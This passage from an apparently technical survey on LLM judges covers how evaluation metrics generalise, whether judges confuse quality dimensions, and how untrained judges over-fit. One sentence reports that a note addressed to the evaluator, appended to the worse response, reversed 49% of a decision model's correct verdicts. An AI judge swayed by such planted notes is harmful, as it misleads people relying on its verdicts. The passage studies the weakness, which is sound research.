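| Fluency | Repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of words |

For instance, "The Harbour Bridge will close on 3 March" might become "The Harbour Bridge will open on 3 March", with the label "inconsistent".

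Some of these labels are wrong. Deleting a few unimportant words can leave a fluent sentence, which the program still labels as bad. It also labels every reference summary as good, although many in CNN/DailyMail are poor.

A more serious risk is that the model learns to recognise the damage in its training examples instead of judging quality. Few real summaries are incoherent because they contain a stray sentence from a different story. Results from versions of UniEval trained on only one dimension suggest that this happens. The version trained on coherence correlated at 0.546 with human ratings of coherence, and the version trained on relevance correlated at 0.543 with the same ratings. These two versions learned from bad examples made in nearly the same way. The version trained on consistency, whose bad examples look quite different, reached 0.472 on consistency but only 0.176 on coherence.

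UniEval was trained in two stages to make it more general. The first stage used 185,523 yes/no questions from other tasks, such as whether one text implies another or whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Without this stage, the average correlation on SummEval fell from 0.474 to 0.422. The second stage used evaluation data and covered one dimension at a time, mixing in some examples from earlier dimensions. Training on all the dimensions at once gave an average correlation of 0.443.

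The final metric has one version for summaries and one for dialogue. Each version was trained on the same corpus its main test set comes from, so familiarity with that corpus could explain much of its performance there.

### DecompEval against UniEval on unfamiliar data

The dialogue version of UniEval was trained on four of the five Topical-Chat dimensions and tested on the fifth, understandability, by changing only the question, to "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.468 on understandability, compared with an average of 0.577 on the other four dimensions. Ke and colleagues report that DecompEval did better on understandability than every other metric they tried, including UniEval.

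The DecompEval paper suggests that UniEval's drop on understandability may come from over-fitting. Understandability could also be harder to score, although DecompEval's steady results across all five dimensions count somewhat against that. This is a mild test of generalisation because the raters judged understandability by whether a reply makes sense given what came before, which is very close to coherence, and the conversations come from the corpus UniEval was trained on.

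Two other, less familiar datasets are SFHOT, with 875 generated sentences about hotels, and SFRES, with 1,181 about restaurants. People rated the sentences for naturalness and informativeness. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Metric | Restaurants, naturalness | Restaurants, informativeness | Hotels, naturalness | Hotels, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompEval | 0.345 | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.302 |
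| UniEval, summary version | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 0.249 |
| UniEval, dialogue version | 0.291 | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| UniEval's model before it learned any dimension | 0.348 | 0.180 | 0.310 | 0.181 |
| Best other untrained metric | 0.219 | 0.177 | 0.242 | 0.172 |

DecompEval clearly outperforms the older untrained metrics, but its lead over the summary version of UniEval comes almost entirely from informativeness. Both metrics compare the text with a reference on that dimension, so the lead is weak evidence about reference-free judging. On naturalness, which needs no reference, they are practically tied (averages of 0.331 and 0.327). The model in the fourth row, trained only on general yes/no questions, judged naturalness about as well as either of them, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on evaluation data.

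Averages over all the dimensions of each dataset make the pattern look much stronger.

| Dataset | DecompEval | UniEval, summary version | UniEval, dialogue version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.359 | **0.474** (home data) | 0.305 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.499 | 0.315 | **0.577** (home data) |
| SFRES | **0.293** | 0.279 | 0.243 |
| SFHOT | **0.309** | 0.285 | 0.244 |

Each version of UniEval outperforms DecompEval on the kind of data it was trained on and does worse on the rest. The summary version trails DecompEval by the most on Topical-Chat (0.184) and by the least on restaurants (0.014) and hotels (0.024).

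The best evidence that UniEval's performance depends on its training data comes from comparing its two versions, which share a base model and a training method. The dialogue version outperforms the summary version by 0.262 on Topical-Chat but trails it by 0.169 on SummEval.

It's much less clear that DecompEval generalises better because it is untrained, since its model is about four times the size of UniEval's. When Ke and colleagues ran DecompEval on a model of UniEval's size, its average on Topical-Chat was 0.324, just 0.009 above the summary version of UniEval, so nearly all of its 0.184 lead disappeared. Still, an untrained judge has the advantage that users can switch to a larger model without retraining anything.

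### How large a difference has to be

A rough standard error for a correlation ρ measured on *n* texts is

(1 − ρ²) / √(*n* − 3)

UniEval's correlation of 0.468 on 360 replies has a standard error of (1 − 0.468²) / √359 = 0.041, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.55. Two intervals this wide overlap unless the correlations differ by more than about 0.16.

However, checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test, because both metrics scored the same replies and the researchers compared them with the same human ratings. If the raters were unusually harsh on one good reply, both correlations fall, so part of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. More of it cancels when the two metrics score the texts similarly. The table uses a standard approximation to show how large a difference must be to reach significance at the 5% level.

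| Test | If each metric had scored different texts | Metrics correlate at 0.5 with each other | Metrics correlate at 0.8 with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability, 360 replies | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Restaurants, 1,181 sentences | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hotels, 875 sentences | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

DecompEval's leads of 0.012 and 0.017 over the summary version on restaurants are below all of these thresholds. Its lead of 0.053 on hotel informativeness would be significant if the two metrics mostly agree with each other, but not otherwise. Averaging over two dimensions lowers the thresholds by a factor of 1.4 at most, so the average leads of 0.014 and 0.024 are also well within the range of chance, unlike the lead of 0.184 on Topical-Chat.

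Anyone who has both sets of scores can get a more accurate threshold than this approximation gives by repeatedly resampling the texts and recomputing the difference. Topical-Chat's replies come in groups of six, so the resampling there should use whole conversations, and the true thresholds are probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

None of this addresses the bigger weakness, that only one dimension was held out. Another thousand replies would make the understandability result more precise but wouldn't show how the two metrics compare on humour or politeness.

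### Fine-tuned judges in 2024

After UniEval, researchers began training larger models to act as judges, usually on verdicts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or people. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) examined four of these judges, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The judges did about as well as GPT-4 or better on their own test sets. For example, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.864 with those in its test set, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4's.

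The researchers then asked about specific aspects, namely factual errors and toxicity. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | Errors in answers | Errors in summaries | Errors in dialogue | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (fine-tuned) | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 77.1% |
| Auto-J (fine-tuned) | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 95.1% |
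| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% |

Huang and colleagues searched for the best score threshold for each fine-tuned judge, but the judges still did much worse than even GPT-3.5, except for Auto-J on errors in answers.

The aspect named in the prompt also made surprisingly little difference. Prometheus did slightly better on all four tests with its original, general prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had removed the judges' ability to follow instructions and turned them into classifiers for one task. As further evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much older kind of model that only assigns labels, on the data used to train JudgeLM, another of the judges. DeBERTa was right 81.3% of the time on JudgeLM's test set, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM. The one clear exception to their conclusion was Auto-J, whose accuracy at picking the safer of two responses rose from 71.8%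 to 86.9% when the prompt named safety.

Changing the format hurt performance as much as changing the aspect. Prometheus was trained to grade one response at a time. When the researchers showed it two responses from JudgeLM's test set and asked for the better one, it was right 24.6% of the time. Grading each response separately and comparing the grades raised accuracy to 54.2%.

These results are dated, since the judges were built on the first two generations of Llama and the general models have also been replaced. But they showed that a high score on a judge's own test set is no evidence that the judge will work elsewhere.

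### Training on many dimensions

One possible remedy is to train on so many dimensions that the judge has to learn to respond to the specific question it is given. Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) tried this with text and images in *UFEval*. They collected 112 dimensions and built FRABench, a dataset of 60,400 response pairs with 325,000 labels marking which response is better on a given dimension. GPT-4o produced most of the labels. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 18 kinds of task and tested it on 10 others, using both dimensions from the training data and 27 new ones.

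The table shows how often each judge agreed with human annotators on the text tasks.

| Judge | New tasks, familiar dimensions | New tasks, new dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| UFEval (7 billion parameters) | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before this training | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Themis, an earlier fine-tuned judge | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 83.2% |

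UFEval scores only 0.7 points lower on new dimensions, about the same drop as GPT-4o, which had no training on any of them. Training on varied dimensions therefore seems to prevent most of the drop on unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't always work. Prometheus was also trained on thousands of criteria and still did badly on factual errors.

Some of the new dimensions are also similar to ones the judge has already learned. Hong and colleagues argue that the method works because dimensions are related, citing engagement, naturalness and creativity as an example. A judge that has learned two of those should have little trouble with the third. On SummEval, UFEval picked the better summary more often than GPT-4o on coherence, fluency and relevance, but less often on consistency (75.2% against 79.1%), which requires checking facts against the article.

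The training labels caused a different kind of over-fitting. On familiar dimensions, UFEval agreed with GPT-4o's labels 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for Claude 3.5. With human labels, Claude was ahead by 4 points. UFEval had evidently learned some of GPT-4o's preferences that people don't share, so a test using only GPT-4o's labels would have wrongly ranked it above Claude.

For a user, it is more practical to compare UFEval with Qwen2-VL-72B, a general model ten times its size that did almost exactly as well without being trained as a judge. Training on many dimensions made a small model about as good as a large one, but not better than the best general models.

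### Trained judges and prompted models in 2026

The trained judges attracting the most interest in 2026 are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer to a question. They write no text, which makes them fast and cheap. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) compared 14 of them with prompted language models. On LLMBar, the benchmark with many misleading responses, the best decision models picked the better response about 88% of the time, the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. In 2024, the fine-tuned judges scored below 50% on each of LLMBar's misleading sets.

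The 14 models scored between 64.0% and 88.5% on LLMBar, and their general ability predicted much of the variation. Scores on two public leaderboards that contain no judging tasks correlated at about 0.95 with judging accuracy, although the leaderboards included only nine and twelve of the models. This suggests that a trained judge now works largely because it is a good general model. However, accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Mercury-Decide scored highest on LLMBar, but adding a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse response reversed 49% of its correct verdicts, compared with about 2% for GPT-5.6.

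*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers a wider range of dimensions and texts, including learner essays, chemistry answers and the Topical-Chat replies. It compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper language models on nine sets of human ratings. The criteria were not tuned for any judge. Each decision model was significantly worse than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

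These studies are good evidence that trained judges' performance no longer collapses outside their own test sets. They are weaker evidence about new dimensions, because they were not designed to exclude any from training. On learner essays, for example, the Decider gave the same score as the raters 47.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% to 29.8% for Jev and the language models. One would want to check the Decider's training data for essay ratings before attributing this result to generalisation.

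Fine-tuning can make a judge worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained all the parameters of a 24-billion-parameter model on 3,349 human preferences, and its accuracy on 590 test pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. The whole loss came from a safety benchmark, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks combined rose by 2.5 points. The researchers used standard settings without adjusting them, so adjusting them might avoid the loss. In a separate comparison, LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters, raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%.

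The same study shows that training can easily exploit a benchmark's quirks. A classifier that saw only the lengths of the two responses was right 80% of the time on LLMBar's misleading pairs, because the worse response is usually longer. On JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other isn't, the same method was right 52% of the time. A judge trained on LLMBar could therefore score well on it by learning to prefer short answers, but do poorly on other data.

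### What a judge can't check without a reference

For many dimensions, the prompt contains all the information the judge needs. It can assess fluency from the text alone, and consistency from the text and the source article. But to assess whether an answer to a factual question is correct, given only the question and the answer, the judge has to recall the relevant facts or infer them. Training on more dimensions doesn't remove this requirement, and neither does splitting the question into narrower ones, because checking a date, for example, still requires the correct date.

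In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), human raters and GPT-5.4 scored answers from a chatbot for students on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 had the passages that the chatbot had retrieved. Its average score was 0.035 above the human average for groundedness, meaning whether those passages support the answer, and 0.202 above it for correctness. Its agreement with the human raters on individual answers, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. A judge can determine from the passages whether an answer is grounded, but it may need other information to determine whether the answer is correct.

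*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites similar evidence that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge knows the answers to 70% of questions and always catches wrong answers to those. On the other 30%, it accepts a plausible wrong answer 80% of the time. If wrong answers are equally common on both kinds of question, the judge accepts 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of them. But a model with similar knowledge will make most of its mistakes on the questions the judge can't answer. If 90% of the wrong answers fall there, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. Judges are therefore least reliable on answers from models like themselves, at least where the mistakes come from missing knowledge.

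Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, so a judge can be useful on some tasks it can't do itself. A judge that can't solve an equation may still be able to substitute the proposed solution and see whether it works. Legal and historical facts can rarely be checked this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test for members of a Polish appeal board, where the examiners expected over 90%. A language model's grades for the candidates' work also differed substantially from the examiners' grades. Gaps in legal knowledge may explain the difference, but the examiners may also have applied standards that legal knowledge wouldn't reveal. A direct test would sort questions by whether the judge can answer them alone and compare how many wrong answers it catches in each group.

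Subramanian's results come close to such a test, because the same judges scored the same responses with and without help. In one condition, the judge compared the two responses directly, and in another, it answered a checklist of 9 to 12 questions about each response. In a third, GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer, and the judge only checked whether a response's final answer agreed with it.

| Judge | JudgeBench, direct | JudgeBench, checklist | JudgeBench, reference | RewardBench 2, direct | RewardBench 2, reference |
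|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 80.6% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0% | 72.3% | 91.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 68.3% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | – | 82.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – | – | 87.8% | – |

Across all 14 decision models, the checklist changed accuracy on JudgeBench by between −3 and +4 points, while the reference raised it by 7 to 21 points. These judges lacked the answer, and dividing the question into a checklist didn't supply it. Without the reference, pplx-flash was 12 points behind Jev, but with it the two did equally well.

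Reasoning can partly replace a reference because the judge can work out its own answer before looking for errors. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, improved from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench when Subramanian let it reason first. With reasoning, it took about two minutes per judgement, compared with less than a second for a decision model of the same size. Reasoning only helps when the judge can derive the answer, so it can't supply facts the judge never learned, such as a date.

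A reference can matter for judging writing quality as well as facts. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score pieces of writing and checked whether it preferred the same piece in a pair as expert annotators did. They then removed parts of its prompt one at a time.

| Prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
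| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

On every task, removing the reference did more harm than removing the rubric. The harm was greatest on writing from scratch, where the judge had no surrounding text, outline or draft to go by. Each task had 50 instructions. If each instruction supplied one pair, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the judge may have done no better than guessing without a reference.

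However, the references in this study were unusually useful. They were mostly professional writing, and Feng and colleagues derived each instruction from its reference, so a text that resembled the reference was almost certain to suit the instruction. References like those in CNN/DailyMail would have helped much less.

Supplying a reference can also make a judge less accurate. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes judges that gave low scores to correct answers because the references didn't include them. The right-hand columns of Subramanian's results may show the same problem. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the reference helped the ten weaker decision models but lowered the accuracy of the four strongest by as much as 7.6 points. Many of the benchmark's questions probably have more than one good answer, and a strong judge that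 can recognise them does worse when it has to look for a particular one.

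## Whether the judge measures the dimension it is asked about

A judge can return a score for any dimension named in its prompt, but the score may reflect a different dimension or a general impression of the text. This problem is called *criterion confusion*. When one impression affects all the scores, psychologists call it a *halo*.

A judge's scores can correlate with human ratings of one dimension while measuring another, because texts that are good in one way are often good in others. Suppose human ratings of coherence and relevance correlate at 0.6. A judge is asked to score coherence, but its scores respond only to relevance and correlate with the human relevance ratings at 0.7. They will then correlate with the coherence ratings at about 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, a respectable result on SummEval.

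### Two ways to test for confusion

One test compares the correlations between dimensions in the judge's scores with those in human ratings. If the judge's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.9 while the human ratings correlate at 0.5, the judge may be giving much the same score for both dimensions.

Noise makes this comparison less clear than it looks. If two qualities truly correlate at ρ, and the errors on them are independent, the correlation between the ratings is

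ρ × √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, meaning the share of their variance that isn't noise. With ρ = 0.6, human ratings with reliabilities of 0.7 will correlate at 0.42, and a steadier judge with reliabilities of 0.95 will correlate at 0.57. The judge seems to blend the dimensions more than people do, but it is only less noisy.

The other test is to damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall. This avoids the problem of qualities that vary together, because the researcher knows what changed. The test works only if the alteration leaves the other qualities intact.

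### Eighteen ways to damage a text

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran the first systematic test of whether LLM judges confuse one quality dimension with another. In their first analysis, on SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores on different dimensions mostly correlated with each other much more strongly than the experts' scores did. Its scores on one dimension sometimes matched the experts' ratings of another dimension better than their ratings of the same one.

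They then defined 11 aspects of quality, arranged in a hierarchy. For example, grammaticality is part of fluency, which is part of readability. They designed 18 alterations, each aimed at one aspect, and had GPT-4 apply them to 1,000 texts. Forty annotators judged a sample to check which aspects each alteration should affect. With detailed definitions, the annotators' judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

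In one example, the text summarises a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. In the altered summary, Brian recommends Apple and warns against Samsung "at all costs". The scores for non-contradiction, faithfulness and overall quality should fall, but those for fluency and grammaticality should stay the same because the new sentences are as well written as the old ones.

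The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Aspect it targets | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
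| One sentence deleted | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered every score by at least 2.5 points. Spelling mistakes also affected scores they shouldn't have, but the judge still distinguished between aspects to some extent, since the fluency score fell far more than the informativeness score.

The last two rows show the opposite fault. Reordering the sentences barely changed the coherence score, and deleting one barely changed informativeness, although people thought both changes should affect those scores. A judge with both faults would report bad grammar in a well-written but false summary, and no loss of information in an incomplete one.

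GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, the fine-tuned judge, was worst at both. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour. The scores still moved together when the prompt contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues suspect that these models are sensitive to grammar and contradiction by default.

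### When qualities really do vary together

One objection to the correlation test is that scores may correlate highly because the qualities they measure do. A system that writes muddled summaries probably also picks the wrong facts.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers, each against a checklist of ten yes/no items. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a statistic that rises when verdicts on different items vary together, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A high KR-20 is therefore not evidence of a halo effect.

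However, the close match was partly luck. The judge's errors tended to occur together, which the similar totals did not show. This clustering raised KR-20 to 0.52 from the roughly 0.47 expected if the errors had been independent.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, allow for shared quality more directly. Take two summaries that people gave 4 out of 5 for coherence. One also has high ratings on everything else, and the other has low ones. A judge with a halo will do well on the first and underrate the second. For each dimension, Li and Chaturvedi divide the texts at every human score level into a half whose other ratings are similar and a half whose other ratings are different. Their measure is

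CorrGap = |correlation in the similar half − correlation in the different half|

A judge that keeps the dimensions apart should score near 0.

Of the 24 combinations of model and prompting method tested, 22 had a statistically significant gap on all four SummEval dimensions. On Topical-Chat, the gap was significant in about half the cases. GPT-5.4 mini, which had the best overall results, still had an average gap of 0.20 on SummEval. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average correlation was only 0.30 in the different half and about twice that in the similar half.

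Some of this gap may come from the human ratings. A coherence rating far from a summary's other ratings is more likely to be a mistake, and a perfect judge would disagree with a mistaken rating. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both halves, which counts against this explanation. This evidence is weaker for SummEval, because the experts could see each other's scores when they revised their ratings.

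Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters score SummEval one dimension at a time, and recorded each model's internal state just before it gave a score. They split this state into *features*, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for features that were more active on summaries the experts had rated well, or more active on those they had rated badly.

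The models represent the dimensions differently, though Gemma's representations still have much in common. If the models applied one general standard, the same features should have appeared for every dimension. To allow for chance, the researchers selected features separately on two halves of the data. The two sets overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen for the same dimension, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different dimensions.

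The judges' fluency scores matched the experts' ratings less well than predictions from their internal states did. A simple statistical model, fitted to the experts' ratings, predicted fluency from the features with an agreement of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, compared with −0.42 and −0.11 for the judges' own scores. This coefficient is lower when a judge is uniformly harsh, so the negative values don't mean that the judges ranked the summaries backwards. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, and the judges were prompted to look for capitalisation errors, which may explain much of the harshness. Fitting the judges' output to the experts' ratings in the same way narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

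The two studies are compatible. A judge can respond to the dimension in its prompt and still let other dimensions influence its score.

### Whether people do any better

Human raters blend dimensions too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* traces the advice to judge each criterion separately back to 1920 research on human raters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbots confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency.

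Human raters differ in how much they blend the dimensions. SummEval's crowd workers rated the four dimensions almost interchangeably, while its experts separated them. Haldar and colleagues found that both their judges' scores were closer to the experts' than to the crowd workers' in this respect, although neither judge grouped the dimensions as the experts did.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared halos in essay scoring between language models and human raters, and published the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. Twelve language models scored 977 essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. The human scores came from two sets of English essays, each scored on several traits by two trained people.

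Because good essays are good in many ways, the study doesn't use raw correlations. A statistical model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the rater and the difficulty of the trait. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts that a rater will give an essay 3 on every trait but the rater gives it 4 on every trait, all the residuals are +1. The study measures the halo as the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different traits.

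By this measure, the language models had a larger halo than people, but the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different traits. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the models had a smaller halo than the people.

| Comparison | Language models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and traits (planned) | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.26, mean 0.15 |
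| Same essays, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed a larger halo effect than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was unplanned and came after the first result was known.

The second comparison may be biased against people, as the first was biased against the language models. The human raters' halos rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the statistical model included the language models' scores. With 11 language models and two people, the estimated quality of each essay probably depended mostly on the language models. A person who rated an essay higher than the language models did would then have positive residuals on every trait, which would count as a halo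 even if the person had judged each trait carefully.

### When a verdict should change

The alteration test has two requirements. A verdict should change when the named quality changes, and it should stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both:

- *S* is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged.
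- *R* is the share of relevant edits that change it.

Neither *S* nor *R* is very informative alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1.

The study tested one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some patients" to "most patients". Others made it more confident, for example by changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain". Irrelevant edits changed the format, word order or formality. Three people labelled the pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the study kept only edits that most of them judged to have the intended effect.

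The seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept *S* at 0.90 or higher. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an *R* of 0.561. The judges noticed wider scope more often (0.383) than greater confidence (0.262), and removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

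A looser cut-off would have raised *R* and lowered *S*, so 0.319 isn't a fixed property of these judges. The study also covers only one quality, and most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. It shows that the judges were insensitive to that quality, as Hu and colleagues found for coherence, but not that other qualities influenced the verdicts.

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time. The judge tested did so for 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but any faulty reversals they missed would make the judge look worse than it is.

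Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal these faults. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from features such as length, punctuation and formatting, which of two responses a dataset labels as better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. RewardBench was designed to prevent a judge from succeeding by choosing the longer response, but choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time.

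This doesn't show that LLM judges rely on such features. The classifiers learned from each dataset's own labels, and they did much worse in the two cases where the researchers could test one on another dataset. But agreeing with 67% of MT-Bench's votes is little evidence that a judge understands quality, since a program that can't follow the content agrees as often.

### Whether narrower questions help

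The evidence is mixed on whether narrower questions reduce the confusion. They might help because "Is every name spelled correctly?" seems to leave less room for a general impression than "Is this summary fluent?"

The best result comes from FactScore, which divides a summary into claims and computes the share that the article supports. When Li and Chaturvedi used it with three models to score consistency on SummEval, its CorrGap was 0.05 to 0.06, which wasn't statistically significant. Judges that reasoned before giving a rating had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. Style and organisation are unlikely to affect the score when the judge checks claims one by one. But a low CorrGap alone doesn't show that a judge is good, because random scores would also have a gap near zero.

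CheckEval's yes/no questions did less well.

| Model | SummEval, one rating | SummEval, CheckEval | Topical-Chat, one rating | Topical-Chat, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.131 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.140 |

The checklist lowered the gap on SummEval and raised it on Topical-Chat. The correlation with human ratings on texts whose quality varies by dimension is more useful, because a halo distorts scores most on those texts. CheckEval's correlation there was lower than the single rating's in all six comparisons, though the two were almost equal on SummEval with Qwen. These results suggest that yes/no questions alone don't stop a judge from confusing dimensions. This may also help explain why decomposed judges such as BinEval have trouble with relevance, but nobody has tested that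 link.

If a general impression affects each sub-answer, averaging over more questions won't remove it. The clustered errors Zhu found show that this can happen even with narrow factual items. People have the same difficulty. In *Plausibility as Failure*, the evaluators kept confusing dimensions after the researchers rewrote the criteria as questions.

Another remedy is to score each dimension in a separate call. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for judging texts by written criteria, makes one call per criterion for this purpose. Sunkavalli found that separate calls lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 for six inexpensive models, five of which improved. Li and Chaturvedi's results were less consistent. Scoring all dimensions together increased the average CorrGap for two models and reduced it for the third, and plenty of confusion remained even when each dimension had its own prompt.

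Telling the judge to ignore other qualities made little difference in Hu and colleagues' study or in Li and Chaturvedi's. Hu and colleagues also had judges list specific problems before scoring, or check their own evaluations against the criterion, but neither reliably helped.

Li and Chaturvedi had more success with a method called DimCheck. The judge writes its reasoning, a model deletes any evidence that concerns only other dimensions, and the judge scores the text again. This lowered the average CorrGap by about 0.02 for each of three models, with little change in overall accuracy. The editing took about six times as long as the original evaluation, and the gap remained significant on every SummEval dimension.

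For some dimensions, a simpler precaution is to withhold material the judge doesn't need. GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency scores when facts conflicted with the source text, which it could hardly have done without access to that text. DecompEval omits the article when it scores fluency, so a conflict with the article can't affect the score. Withholding the article won't help separate relevance from consistency, because the judge needs it for both.

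## How an untrained judge can still over-fit

An untrained judge can over-fit even though its parameters never change, because someone still has to choose its prompt, its checklist questions, how much each answer counts and what score a text needs to pass. If they choose whatever best matches a set of human ratings, the judge can over-fit to those ratings. Over-fitting can also arise later, when a model revises the checklist or when developers train a text generator to score well on it.

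### Choosing questions on the test data

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a checklist, tries them all on Topical-Chat's 360 replies, and reports the one that correlates best with human ratings. Suppose the versions are in fact equally good, and each would have a correlation of 0.4 if there were unlimited replies. With 360 replies, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.044, so the version the researcher reports will have scored higher than the others only by luck.

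The versions share some of their luck because they score the same replies. If the errors in two versions' measured correlations themselves correlate at *c*, the best version will look too good by about

0.044 × √(1 − *c*) × *m*

where *m* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.38 for 71).

| Versions tried | Inflation if *c* = 0.5 | Inflation if *c* = 0.8 |
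|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 71 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

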